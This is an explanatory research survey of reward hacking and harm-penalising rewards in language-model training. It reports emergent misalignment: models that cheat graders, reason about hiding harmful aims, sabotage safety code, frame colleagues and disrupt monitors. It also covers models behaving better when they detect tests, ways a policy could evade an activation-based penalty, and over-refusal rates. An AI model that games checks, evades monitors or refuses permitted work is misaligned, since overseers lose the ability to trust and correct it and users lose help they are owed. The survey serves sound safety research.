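In September 2026, OpenAI reported a larger improvement on a related problem. The Hugging Face incident had prompted it to build a test of whether agents go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards that OpenAI applies in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI also ran a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra triggered about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Both results concern misaligned behaviour more broadly,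 so they don't give Astra's rate of reward hacking.

A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI acknowledges this limitation in Astra's system card. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 identified all the transcripts from a set of reward-hacking tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of transcripts from real use. In its reasoning, the model discussed how it was being graded or overseen in 76% of those tests and 0.12% of real conversations. OpenAI found that this kind of reasoning increased during reinforcement learning in o3 and newer models.

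Production traffic avoids much of this problem, but serious hacks can be rare there and hard to detect. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive in 1.6% of production traffic, significantly less often than GPT-5.1. That figure combines reward hacking with several other behaviours, including fabricated citations and false claims about tools.

### From cheating on code to other misconduct

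A model that cheats on programming tests produces bad code. Rewarding this cheating could also make the model deceptive or destructive in unrelated situations, which would be far more worrying. This effect is called emergent misalignment. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported it in November 2025, and Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce it in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026).

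The Anthropic group started with a pretrained model and gave it information about ways to cheat on coding tasks. In the main version, they continued pretraining on a mixture of 99% ordinary text and 1% invented articles, papers and blog posts that described the cheats. In another version, they put the information in the prompt. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on some of Anthropic's real coding environments, where the cheats worked.

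The model learned to cheat on programming exercises, and it also behaved worse on unrelated tests. When MacDiarmid and colleagues asked it about its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about hiding harmful aims behind an appearance of good behaviour. When they asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. The invented documents didn't raise misalignment before reinforcement learning began, which suggests that the rewarded cheating caused it. Anthropic's production models Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 showed no misalignment on the same tests.

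Three measures reduced the wider misconduct:

- **Preventing the hacks.** If the model never earned reward by cheating, the misconduct didn't develop.
- **More varied safety training.** Training on ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Adding more varied situations to the safety training helped.
- **Inoculation prompting.** During reinforcement learning, the prompt told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated in almost every attempt, but misalignment on the other tests fell by 75–90%.

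Inoculation prompting is a possible remedy and also useful evidence about the mechanism. The rewarded actions were the same with and without permission to cheat, so the actions alone can't explain the misconduct. A likely explanation is that rewarding a model for something it associates with bad behaviour makes it more likely to behave badly in general. Permission weakens that association. But permission doesn't make the cheating less common, so a developer would still need to fix the graders to get a useful programming model.

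As with refusals and tool calls, safety learned in conversation carried over only partly to actions.

### The UK AI Security Institute's reproduction

Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, trained open models on competition programming problems whose graders could be fooled in three ways. The models were Olmo 3, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, with 20 and 120 billion. They were trained with a variant of GRPO. Passing the tests earned 4 points and correct formatting earned 1.

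They also gave the models information about the cheats in two ways. In the prompted version, they described the cheats in the instructions and told the model not to use them. All four models still learned to cheat at most settings of the KL penalty. In the other version, they trained the models on about 70,000 invented documents before reinforcement learning and didn't mention cheating in the prompts. Both Olmo models then learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

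Wider misconduct was less consistent. The overall score averages six tests. Most of the increase came from Frame Colleague, which tests whether a model will put the blame on a colleague, and Monitor Disruption, which tests whether it will interfere with oversight. The table gives the percentage of misaligned responses in some of the runs that learned to cheat:

| Model and source of information | Average of six tests | Frame Colleague | Monitor Disruption |
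|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, prompt, no KL penalty | 4.0 | 18 | 1 |
| Olmo 32B, prompt, no KL penalty | 6.4 | 27 | 7 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, prompt, no KL penalty | 4.1 | 4 | 18 |
| Olmo 7B, documents, first run | 12.8 | 65 | 4 |
| Olmo 7B, documents, second run | 10.0 | 39 | 10 |
| Olmo 32B, documents, first run | 6.3 | 25 | 9 |
| Olmo 32B, documents, second run | 5.7 | 15 | 15 |

In the first Olmo 7B run with documents, Frame Colleague alone accounts for almost 11 of the 12.8 points. The two runs of that model differed only in their random seed, yet their Frame Colleague rates were 65% and 39%. A single run is therefore weak evidence of how much misconduct a method will produce.

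Golechha and colleagues also trained control models in the same way but with the cheats disabled. After training with documents, Olmo 32B became significantly more misaligned than its control. The evidence for Olmo 7B was weaker because its control also became slightly more misaligned, so some of the misconduct may come from reinforcement learning on code in general.

Training on the invented documents significantly raised the misalignment scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B before any reinforcement learning, whereas the Anthropic group had found no such increase. Rewarded cheating therefore can't explain all of the misconduct in those two models after training on the documents.

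### Cheating without wider misconduct

Researchers in MATS, an AI safety fellowship programme, removed both the documents and the hints. They trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, on varied coding environments with exploitable graders. The models had to discover the exploits themselves, and some had to work out which exploit suited a task rather than repeat one that always worked.

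Both models learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before doing so. Training also made them cheat more on several tests they hadn't trained on, especially when the task involved code or had an obvious score. On other tests, they often gave up after trying one idea, or never looked for a weakness in the grader. The MATS group interprets this as evidence that the models had learned a set of techniques and a mild preference for using them, rather than a general drive to maximise reward.

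They found almost no wider misconduct. Scores stayed near zero on the six tests from Anthropic's experiment, except that Kimi sometimes interfered with monitoring, as it had before training.

The MATS group then tried to produce misconduct with the opposite of inoculation prompting. Partway through training, they added a prompt saying that cheating was completely unacceptable. If cheating spreads because it breaks a moral rule, this prompt should have increased the misconduct. The models briefly cheated less and then resumed, and their scores on the misalignment tests didn't change. The models never mentioned the prohibition in the transcripts the group read.

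OpenAI's study of reasoning about graders gives some support to this result. OpenAI found no sign that its model had adopted a malicious persona, even when it took misaligned actions. But successful reward hacks were very rare in that training, so the study wasn't a strong test of whether rewarded hacking spreads.

### Why the experiments disagree

Anthropic and the UK institute gave their models information about the exploits, while the MATS models found the exploits themselves. Documents about reward hacking could teach a model to see many separate tricks as one kind of behaviour and to associate it with bad character. Two of the UK institute's models became more misaligned from documents alone, which fits this idea. However, Anthropic also saw misconduct when it used prompts instead of documents, so documents can't be necessary.

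The choice of model probably matters at least as much. The UK institute and the MATS group both trained GPT-OSS 120B and got similar results. In the UK institute's prompted runs, the model's misconduct rose very little. When Golechha and colleagues accidentally combined documents with prompts, the model learned to cheat and its misalignment score fell significantly. The clearest increases came from Anthropic's pretrained model and the two Olmo models, none of which had been fully post-trained. GPT-OSS and Kimi had already completed post-training when reinforcement learning on exploitable tasks began.

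Previous safety training may therefore have separated cheating on code from other misconduct. The MATS group found that both finished models became broadly misaligned when trained to imitate insecure code, so the safety training can't have made them immune. Imitation may change a model's character more than reinforcement learning does.

The variety of exploits is another possible cause. The UK institute's environments had three exploits that models could memorise, while the MATS group's had many. A model that uses the same few exploits everywhere might learn something general about itself, while one that needs different exploits for different tasks might learn only how to use them. This fits the difference between the two groups' results, but Anthropic's production environments were probably varied too, and its model showed the most misconduct.

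A KL penalty may explain some of the variation in the UK institute's results. With a larger penalty, Olmo 32B more often worked on an honest solution in its reasoning and then cheated without mentioning it. Golechha and colleagues suggest that such cheating may be closer to a memorised habit and so less likely to spread. A KL penalty is unlikely to explain the MATS result, because the MATS group didn't use one.

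To separate these causes, researchers could train one pretrained model on the same exploitable tasks, with and without documents and with and without full post-training. They would need several seeds for each combination and controls with the exploits disabled. No group has published that comparison.

Emergent misalignment also probably does not explain the harmful queries that Yang, Padarha and colleagues found after search training. Their agents earned most of their reward by answering ordinary questions correctly, so training reinforced little dishonest behaviour.

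### Training a model's character first

Developers increasingly train models to follow a constitution, a document describing how the model should behave. If this training gave a model a stable character, it might stop later rewards from teaching the model to cheat. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested this with GPT-OSS 20B in *It's Just a Small Weapon*.

Researchers wrote constitutions with five rules. Three were to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. The other two were preferences for certain cheeses and for America. The original model had neither preference, so it was easy to see whether the training had worked. They trained the model on documents about the constitution, then on answers written with the constitution in view, and finally by reinforcement learning with a judge that rewarded following it. The resulting models adopted both preferences and cheated less on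 School of Reward Hacks, a set of short text tasks that reveal how an answer will be scored.

They then trained the models on some of the MATS group's exploitable coding environments. The original GPT-OSS 20B's rate of cheating on a set of impossible programming problems rose from 3% to 38%. The character-trained models learned to cheat on such problems too, and continuing to reward them for following the constitution didn't reduce the cheating. On School of Reward Hacks, the character-trained models still cheated less than the original model, so some of the effect of the earlier training lasted on tasks unlike those used in reinforcement learning.

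A second experiment rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. Here the reward directly favoured harm. The table gives the percentage of rewritten requests from a separate test set that received seriously harmful answers:

| Model | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82 | about the same as the character-trained models |
| Character-trained models | 60 | about the same as the original model |
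| Character-trained models, constitution still rewarded | lower than without that reward | 65 |

The original model's rate before this training was 8%. Character training slowed the change about as much without the rule against harm as with it, so the delay didn't come specifically from learning that rule. Explaining the reasons for the rules also made little difference.

Character training changed how the models justified harmful answers. In 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models argued in their reasoning that the rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original model did this in 34% of its harmful answers, and often treated a dangerous request as an ordinary mathematics problem.

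Khursheed and colleagues also cite Jose and Stastny (2026), who found that documents presenting reward hacking as acceptable didn't prevent emergent misalignment once a model had learned to hack. Inoculation may therefore be less effective when permission is given in advance than when it is given in the prompt while the model is earning the reward.

Character training also made some cheating harder to detect. On the impossible programming tasks, monitors caught a smaller share of the character-trained models' hacks than of the original model's. GPT-OSS 120B's habit of writing "let's cheat" in the MATS experiments is easy for a monitor to flag, but a model that has learned both to follow rules and to earn reward by breaking them may write a more persuasive excuse.

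## Adding harm to the reward

The simplest remedy for a reward that ignores harm is to subtract points for it. How many points this takes depends on what else the model produces. In the earlier example, GRPO sampled five attempts at the question of when chemists first made sarin. Two gave the right answer, one of them after searching for how to make the nerve agent, and both had an advantage of +1.19. Suppose a judge notices the harmful query and the developer deducts a penalty from that attempt's reward. All five advantages then change:

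| Penalty | Harmless search, correct | Harmful search, correct | Answered 1939 | Answered 1945 | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.19 | +1.19 | −0.48 | −0.72 | −1.19 |
| 0.5 | +1.76 | +0.29 | −0.29 | −0.59 | −1.17 |
| 1.0 | +1.90 | −0.81 | 0.00 | −0.27 | −0.81 |
| 5.0 | +0.84 | −1.96 | +0.45 | +0.39 | +0.28 |

A penalty of 0.5 halves the attempt's reward but leaves it above the group's average, so training still reinforces the harmful query. An attempt has a negative advantage when its reward is lower than the average of the other attempts. The other four average 0.375, so the penalty must exceed 0.625 to make the advantage negative.

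The break-even point therefore depends on how hard the question is. If the other four attempts had all found the answer through harmless searches, any penalty would have been enough. If they had all scored 0.2, only a penalty above 0.8 would have worked. A fixed penalty is least effective on hard questions, where a harmful search may be the only way the model has found to get the answer. It becomes more effective as the model improves. With a penalty of 0.5, the harmful attempt falls below average once the others average more than 0.5.

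A very large penalty causes a different problem. With a penalty of 5.0, the harmful attempt lowers the average reward so much that both wrong answers and the needless refusal have positive advantages, so training makes them more likely. The larger standard deviation also shrinks the gap in advantage between the harmless correct answer and the refusal from 2.38 to 0.56.

### The SafeSearch reward

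Zhan and colleagues designed *SafeSearch* to reduce the harm they had measured in search agents. They mixed the 79,168 factual questions from their ordinary search training with 12,204 harmful requests from WildTeaming, the collection of disguised requests. They mixed the two because previous work had found that safety training in a separate round after ordinary training often made models less capable. They trained on the shuffled mixture with PPO and a KL coefficient of 0.01.

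Each kind of prompt has its own reward. A factual question earns 1 for an exact match, minus 0.1 for bad formatting. A well-formatted response to a harmful request earns

$$r = 0.5\left(s + 0.01\sum_{t} 0.9^{\,t-1}\, v_t\right)$$

Here $s$ is the score for the final answer and $v_t$ is the score for search $t$, with at most three searches. A judge model, GPT-OSS-20B, assigns both. An unsafe answer gets $s = -1.5$. A safe answer gets a helpfulness score from 1 to 4, where 1 is a bare refusal, 3 is a partial answer or a useful alternative, and 4 is a full answer. A safe query gets $v_t = 1$ and an unsafe query gets $v_t = -3.5$. Bad formatting cancels any positive score for the answer and adds a small penalty.

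A bare refusal without a search therefore receives a reward of 0.5, a useful safe alternative 1.5, and an unsafe answer −0.75. These values discourage blanket refusal, but they also encourage accepting some risk of an unsafe answer. If attempting the useful alternative produces an unsafe answer with probability $p$, its expected reward is $1.5 - 2.25p$, which is higher than the reward for refusing when $p$ is below about 44%.

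The query term is tiny compared with the helpfulness term. An unsafe first query lowers the reward by 0.0175, while one extra point of helpfulness raises it by 0.5, so a harmful search that made the final answer slightly more helpful would still increase the total reward. Zhan and colleagues attach the query score to the marker that closes the query, so under PPO it affects the credit for the text up to that point but not for the answer that follows.

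### What each part contributed

The 7-billion-parameter agent's rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT was 36.3% with the ordinary search reward and 3.3% with SafeSearch, compared with 14.3% for the plain model. Accuracy on factual questions did not fall. It was 54.9% on TriviaQA with either reward, and SafeSearch raised it from 38.3% to 39.8% on HotpotQA and from 38.7% to 40.8% on Bamboogle, a set of 125 difficult questions.

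Zhan and colleagues also trained versions without the query term, without the helpfulness score, and without either. In the versions without the helpfulness score, every safe answer earned a flat 4. The table shows average helpfulness over safe answers.

| Reward, 7B agent | Harmful, RRB (%) | Harmful, StrongREJECT (%) | Harmful, WildTeaming (%) | Helpfulness, StrongREJECT | Searched, StrongREJECT (%) |
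|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 32.4 | 36.3 | 87.3 | 2.24 | 68.6 |
| SafeSearch | 6.7 | 3.3 | 15.6 | 2.62 | 4.9 |
| Without query term | 10.2 | 9.5 | 23.8 | 2.36 | 27.9 |
| Without helpfulness | 5.8 | 6.3 | 10.1 | 1.95 | 19.9 |
| Final safety alone | 4.8 | 2.7 | 5.9 | 1.83 | 1.4 |

Rewarding only the safety of the final answer produced the least harm on all three test sets. It also produced the least helpful answers and almost no searching on StrongREJECT. With a flat reward for safety, a refusal gets the same reward as the best safe answer, so the model gains nothing by attempting more. This version also had the lowest accuracy on Bamboogle, 32.3%, though the difference from the ordinary agent is only eight questions.

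Adding the query term lowered the harmful rate on every test set when the reward included helpfulness, but raised it on every set when the reward did not, for example from 5.9% to 10.1% on WildTeaming. Zhan and colleagues say the rise occurs because rewarding safe queries encourages searching, which makes answers richer but riskier. The search rates fit this explanation only when the reward leaves out helpfulness. When helpfulness was included, adding the query term cut searching on StrongREJECT from 27.9% to 4.9%.

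SafeSearch therefore reduces harm largely by stopping the agent from searching on harmful requests. That is often the right response, but it makes the results weaker evidence for the claim by Zhan's group that the query term taught the agent to write safe queries. Their example is a request for effective methods of discrimination. The agent trained without the query term searched for common methods of discrimination, while the SafeSearch agent searched for ways to combat discrimination.

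Some of these differences may not appear again if the training is repeated. The reported variation over three runs also covers models that had no training, so it seems to come from repeated testing rather than repeated training. A larger weight on the query term had little effect on safety but made accuracy on factual questions more variable.

The 3-billion-parameter agent improved less. Its harmful rate fell from 63.5% to 15.0% on StrongREJECT but was still 48.9% on WildTeaming, even though the harmful training requests also came from WildTeaming.

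Training with a harm term in the reward worked far better than filtering. Removing unsafe documents from the search results lowered the 7-billion-parameter agent's harmful rate on StrongREJECT only from 36.3% to 35.2%, and skipping unsafe queries did little more. Filtering doesn't change the policy, so an agent that complies with harmful requests can still write a harmful answer from memory or from documents that look harmless. Training with a harm term changes how readily the model complies.

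### Over-refusal and errors by the judge

An agent can avoid every harm penalty by refusing anything that sounds dangerous. Zhan and colleagues checked for this with 300 prompts from OR-Bench, a set of requests that sound harmful but are meant to be acceptable. The ordinary search agent refused 1.0% of them, the untrained agent 5.4%, and the SafeSearch agent 12.1%. Without the helpfulness score, the SafeSearch agent refused 27.3%.

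Helpfulness scoring therefore prevents more than half of the refusals, but SafeSearch still refuses about twelve times as often as the agent it is meant to replace. Some of these refusals are only partial. One prompt asked for harmless compounds that look dangerous when mixed, for a video. The agent declined to imitate dangerous reactions but offered safe alternatives, and the test counted this as a refusal.

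The judge can cause over-refusal too. Zhan's group instructed it to label an answer or query unsafe in uncertain cases. That bias does limited damage on harmful requests but could do a lot on ordinary questions. Suppose 1% of an agent's queries are harmful, and a judge catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the harmless ones. About 85% of its penalties would then fall on harmless queries. SafeSearch avoids this by applying the harm term only to requests from the harmful set. As a result, a harmful query written while answering a factual question goes unpenalised, as in the sarin example.

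Choosing a better judge helps, and judges differ widely in accuracy. Llama Guard 4, a widely used safety classifier, agreed with human safety labels 78.1% of the time, 11 percentage points less than GPT-OSS-20B. The judge must also score very many training attempts, which favours smaller models.

Training can also exploit whatever the judge gets wrong. GPT-OSS-20B supplied the SafeSearch reward and then graded the results, so an agent that had learned to please this particular judge would have looked better than it was. When Claude Sonnet 4 graded the same agents, the fall in harm held up, from 40.6% to 5.9% on StrongREJECT and from 34.5% to 7.2% on RRB. The gain in helpfulness did not:

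| Average helpfulness of safe answers | RRB | StrongREJECT | WildTeaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B: ordinary agent → SafeSearch | 2.55 → 2.76 | 2.24 → 2.62 | 2.88 → 2.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4: ordinary agent → SafeSearch | 2.38 → 2.27 | 2.04 → 2.04 | 2.69 → 2.46 |

The agent most likely learned to produce some features that GPT-OSS-20B scores highly and Claude does not. Both judges' scores agreed only moderately with human ratings of helpfulness, so Claude's scores aren't a perfect reference either. Still, if this explanation is right, it is a mild case of reward hacking inside the part of the reward meant to make the agent behave well.

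### Reading harm from a model's activations

Yang and colleagues took a different approach that needs no judge during training. They had already found a direction in the instruction-tuned model's activations that affects how safe its queries are. Yang and colleagues turned this direction into a penalty, in a method they call representation-guided training:

1. Before training, they compute the direction once and set aside a frozen copy of the instruction-tuned model.
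2. The policy answers an ordinary factual question with the help of searches, and an exact match determines the task reward $r_{\text{task}}$.
3. They cut the resulting text off at the marker that opens the search and run it through the frozen copy.
4. They take the frozen copy's activation at that marker and measure how far it points along the direction. The penalty $p$ is this projection if it is positive and zero otherwise.
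5. GRPO trains the policy with the reward $r = r_{\text{task}} - \lambda p$.

They tried 8, 16 and 32 for the weight $\lambda$ and chose 16. The penalty increased the compute for each step by only 0.3%, because the frozen copy processes the text once and doesn't generate a judgement.

Although the training questions were harmless, 9.7% of Qwen's queries and 13.6% of Llama's fell on the side of the direction labelled harmful, with an average projection of about 0.04. Multiplying that by 16 gives a penalty of about 0.64, which is nearly two-thirds of the reward for a correct answer and just above the break-even point in the sarin example.

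After 200 steps, the trained models scored about the same as the instruction-tuned models when a search came before the refusal:

| Search first | Instruction-tuned | After training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, refusal | 75.3 | 74.0 |
| Qwen 7B, answer safety | 74.8 | 74.3 |
| Qwen 7B, query safety | 37.0 | 39.7 |
| Llama 3B, refusal | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Llama 3B, answer safety | 78.1 | 82.3 |
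| Llama 3B, query safety | 22.5 | 24.8 |

Yang and colleagues say the penalty restores the safety of instruction tuning, and it does undo most of the damage from search training. But query safety scores of 39.7 and 24.8 are still poor. The instruction-tuned models were already unsafe in this condition before search training.

### The random direction and the empty query

Yang and colleagues repeated the training with a random direction to check that the particular direction matters. Safety did not recover, but none of the 30,016 queries in that run had a positive projection, so the model never received a penalty.

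They conclude that harmless queries lie on the negative side of any random direction. That can't be right, because reversing a random direction gives an equally random one, on which those queries would all have positive projections. More likely, activations at the same marker share a large component, which gives all their projections onto a given direction the same sign. A fair control would use random directions that trigger a penalty as often and as strongly as the real one.

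The random-direction run also serves as a control for the training settings. The penalty runs had a KL coefficient of 0.01, ten times that of the main runs, and much smaller batches. Either change might have kept the models closer to their safe starting point. The number of queries in the random-direction run suggests that it used the same settings, and it amounted to training with no penalty. Safety didn't recover in that run, so the settings alone can't explain the improvement.

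Two further runs on Qwen tested harmful training data. Adding 8,000 harmful requests to the factual questions, with only the penalty as their reward, worked about as well as using factual questions alone. After training on 32,000 harmful requests with only the penalty, the model either stopped searching or wrote the single word "query" as its search. That reward did not favour useful searches, so an agent could lose the ability to search usefully without losing any reward.

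### What the penalty can detect

The empty query also points to a weakness in where the activation is measured, which is at the marker that opens the search, before the model has written any of the query. A language model's activation at one position depends only on the text up to that position, so the penalty can't depend on the query's words. After the same preceding text, "query" gets the same penalty as a detailed request for instructions.

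It can detect a context in which a harmful query seems likely. In the sarin example, the model might reason in one attempt that it needs sarin's history and in another that it needs the method of making it. The frozen copy could give different projections for these two attempts. If the model wrote the same reasoning in both and then searched for different things, both would get the same penalty. If it opened a search immediately in all five attempts, the penalty would be the same for each and would cancel out of the advantages.

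A policy could learn to evade this penalty. Measuring with the frozen copy has an advantage over reading internal representations from the model in training, because the policy can't lower the penalty by changing its own representations. It has to change the text, but the easiest change may be to add a harmless-sounding sentence before the same query.

In Qwen's training, about 65% of queries triggered the penalty during the first 25 steps and fewer than 1% did by step 50. Yang and colleagues interpret this drop as the model having learned what the penalty was meant to teach, but the same drop would occur if the model had learned only to write safer introductions.

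The test results support the more optimistic reading. In some tests, the model had to begin with a search, which left no room for an introduction, and a separate judge scored the queries. The queries themselves must therefore have improved. But the group tested the models with the same early-search methods it had used to diagnose the problem, and did not try attacks designed to defeat the penalty. Measuring at the marker that closes the query would let the penalty depend on the query's wording and would add little overhead.

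The training result shows that penalising a positive projection helped in these runs, but it doesn't resolve the puzzle of the direction's sign.

### A limit on expected harm

SafeSearch and representation-guided training both set a price on harm, and the designer has to guess the right price. An alternative is to set a limit on how much harm is acceptable and let training find the price. If $J_R$ is the policy's expected task reward, $J_C$ its expected harm and $d$ the limit, the aim is

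$$\max_\pi \; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

The usual method combines the two in a single expression called the Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

Training adjusts the policy to increase this expression. After each batch it also adjusts $\lambda$, known as the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big)$$

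The step size $\alpha$ controls how fast the multiplier changes. Suppose harm is the share of attempts that contain a harmful query, the limit is 1%, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. If 5% of attempts in a batch contain one, the multiplier rises by 0.02. After 50 such batches it has risen by 1.0, enough to turn the harmful sarin attempt's advantage negative. Once the rate drops below 1%, the multiplier falls and accuracy regains weight relative to harm.

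*SafeDojo* (2026) trains robot models in this way. It argues that a fixed penalty is sensitive to its hand-chosen weight and that training can still favour high-scoring attempts that exceed the limit on harm. The sarin attempt with a penalty of 0.5 is an example.

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows that when developers use a multiplier with GRPO and subtract the penalty before dividing by the group's standard deviation, changing the multiplier also changes the weight of everything else in the reward. In the sarin table, for example, as the penalty rose from 0 to 0.5 and then to 5, the gap between the harmless correct answer and the refusal went from 2.38 to 2.94 and then to 0.56, although neither attempt contained anything harmful.

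Girgis and colleagues instead standardise the task reward and the harm separately, then combine them. In the sarin group, the harmful attempt has a standardised reward of +1.19 and a standardised harm of +2, for a combined advantage of $1.19 - 2\lambda$. This is negative when the multiplier $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.6. The other four attempts all have a standardised harm of −0.5, so the gap between the correct answer and the refusal stays at 2.38 for any $\lambda$. In their own version, the weights on reward and harm add up to 1, so a heavier weight on harm reduces the weight on the task reward but has no further effect on it.

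They tested the method in a small grid game with lava and a battery, in simulated driving, and on mathematics problems. In the grid game, the limits were 1% each for stepping on lava and letting the battery run low. They report that the method kept to such limits better than the usual order of operations and did at least as well on the tasks. None of these tests involved a search agent.

Separate standardisation doesn't solve the problem of uniform groups. If all five attempts contain a harmful query, each one's harm equals the group average, so the harm term contributes nothing, however large the multiplier. The model must produce at least one harmless attempt before GRPO can reinforce it.

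### What an average limit allows

Ideally, every response would stay within the limit. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that this is hard to enforce with neural networks because it applies to every possible response, so many methods limit the expected harm instead. Under a 1% limit of this kind, an agent that writes a million queries a day may still write 10,000 harmful ones. If the harm score is graded, a few very dangerous answers can also add as much to the average as many mildly objectionable ones.

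The average also depends on the training questions. On ordinary factual questions, a search agent might write a harmful query only 0.1% of the time. It would then meet a 1% limit from the start, the multiplier would fall to zero, and the constraint would have no effect on how the model handles a request about money laundering. A developer would need to include harmful requests in the training set and give them a separate limit.

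*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that the Lagrangian method doesn't guarantee a policy that is both safe and as useful as the limit permits. It replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed weight on the excess, $\max(0,\, J_C - d)$. The limit still applies to average harm, and the penalty applies only when the average exceeds it, but the weight doesn't shrink after a run of batches below the limit. The designer must again choose a weight, although the paper reports that any reasonable value was enough.

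*GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), a test of language-model agents on clinical tasks, used the method from Girgis's group with one limit for safety and another for the cost of diagnosis. It also restricted the agent to actions valid at each point.

### Comparing whole attempts

Harm is difficult to score numerically when attempts differ mainly in timing. An agent might refuse a malicious instruction at once, or open several sensitive files before refusing. A judge that scores each attempt separately may give both similar marks because both end in refusal. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a judge to compare attempts with each other.

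Their method, MOSAIC, has the agent plan, optionally write a safety check, and then call a tool, answer, or call a special refusal tool that ends the attempt. Because refusing is a tool call, it has a valid format, unlike the plain-prose refusals that earlier rewards scored at zero. The agent trains on about 2,000 problems from Agent-SafetyBench, which include harmful requests, harmless ones, and tasks that an agent can do safely or unsafely.

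The policy makes four attempts at each task. A judge model compares every pair of attempts and picks the safer and more appropriate one. An attempt earns 1 point for each comparison it wins and 0.5 for each tie, so its score lies between 0 and 3. The reward is this score plus at most 2 points for format, minus a penalty for long turns. GRPO then trains the policy on this reward.

Pairwise scoring can distinguish attempts that would otherwise get the same mark, but it has no absolute standard. The judge awards exactly six points over six comparisons, so the four scores in a group always average 1.5. If all four attempts are harmful, the least harmful still scores above the average, and training reinforces it.

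Agarwal and colleagues tested three open models before and after training. One test, AgentHarm, pairs malicious tasks with harmless versions. Another, Agent Security Bench, measures how often hidden or openly planted instructions hijack the agent. "Direct" attacks in the table are instructions placed in the user's prompt.

| Measure | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 4B Thinking | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm score on malicious tasks | 0.18 → 0.09 | 0.09 → 0.08 | 0.06 → 0.09 |
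| Malicious tasks refused (%) | 74 → 87 | 86 → 89 | 94 → 88 |
| Harmless tasks refused (%) | 13 → 15 | 13 → 23 | 43 → 19 |
| Direct attacks that succeeded (%) | 55 → 42 | 46 → 29 | 19 → 28 |
| Harmless tasks completed (%) | 90 → 84 | 44 → 85 | 78 → 91 |

Only Qwen2.5 clearly fits the claim that the method reduces harm. Phi-4 became less safe on all three measures of harm in the table, and the success rate of attacks hidden in tool results rose from 28% to 39%, but it also refused fewer harmless tasks. Qwen3's largest gain was in completing ordinary tasks, though it also refused more of the harmless requests on AgentHarm. Agarwal and colleagues describe this as correcting each model's main weakness. Another interpretation is that training moves each model towards the balance that the judge scores highest, which may be less cautious than the model was before.

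Comparing attempts does seem to reduce harm. Qwen2.5's harm score was 0.18 before this training, 0.14 after training with a separate score for each attempt, and 0.09 after training with comparisons. Direct attacks succeeded 51% of the time with separate scores and 42% with comparisons. The model completed slightly more harmless tasks with separate scores, 89% against 84%.

The written safety check matters only for some models. Without it, Qwen2.5 refused 59% of malicious tasks instead of 87%. But the trained Qwen3 wrote a check on 0.1% of its turns and still refused 89%. Instructions alone can also provide much of the benefit. Giving OpenAI's GPT-4o the check and the refusal tool, without training, lowered its harm score from 0.31 to 0.07, but also raised its refusals of harmless tasks from none to 19%.

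### A prefix in place of a new reward

Safety can also improve without changing the reward or the weights. Hahm and colleagues found that training agents on harmless tasks made them less likely to refuse harmful ones. To counter this, the researchers inserted the same text at the start of every response. Starting with "I can't" makes agents refuse too many harmless tasks, so the researchers searched for better wording.

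Their method, PING, has GPT-4o propose five prefixes per round for 20 rounds. Each prefix's score is its success rate on a few harmless tasks plus its refusal rate on a few harmful ones. The best prefixes serve as examples for later rounds, and the method selects the one with the highest score. For web agents, this selection used only seven harmless and seven harmful tasks.

The chosen prefixes raised the refusal rate on harmful tasks by an average of 68.3 percentage points for web agents and 44.6 for coding agents. Success on harmless tasks fell by an average of 1.8 points. The Llama web agent refused 79.4% of harmful tasks when its own response began with a prefix, but only 14.3% when the optimised text came at the end of the user's prompt.

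The results for coding were more uneven. With the prefix, the Llama coding agent refused only 35.6% of harmful tasks. WildGuard, a separate model that screens requests, caught 12.2% on its own, and the two together reached 39.1%. Hahm's group could not write the beginning of Gemini 2.0 Flash's responses, so they put the text at the end of the user prompt. With that text, Gemini refused 69.5% of harmful tasks. WildGuard alone caught 26.9%, and the two together reached 80.8%.

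These agents learned by imitation, so it is unclear how well a prefix would work after reinforcement learning. There is some reason to doubt that it would work well for search, because a short refusal placed before an early search only partly restored Qwen's query safety and hardly helped Llama's. A prefix also protects only the deployments that use it. Anybody who downloads the model's weights can leave it out, whereas a change made by training comes with the weights.

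### OpenAI's alignment reward models

Commercial developers have begun to say that they include harm, or something close to it, in their rewards. In its August 2026 report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it plans to use alignment reward models across its reinforcement learning to identify and discourage unsafe or misaligned behaviour. It also plans to improve these models' coverage, sensitivity and consistency so that they remain active across different tasks and stages of training.

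This is broader than SafeSearch, which applies its harm term only to a set of harmful requests. Breadth matters because the agents in the incident did damage while attempting tasks that OpenAI had assigned. The plan gives no formulas, weights or results, so readers can't tell whether the penalties would outweigh the reward for finishing a task. It does include thresholds at which staff would intervene in a training run, which would limit the damage if the penalties were too small.

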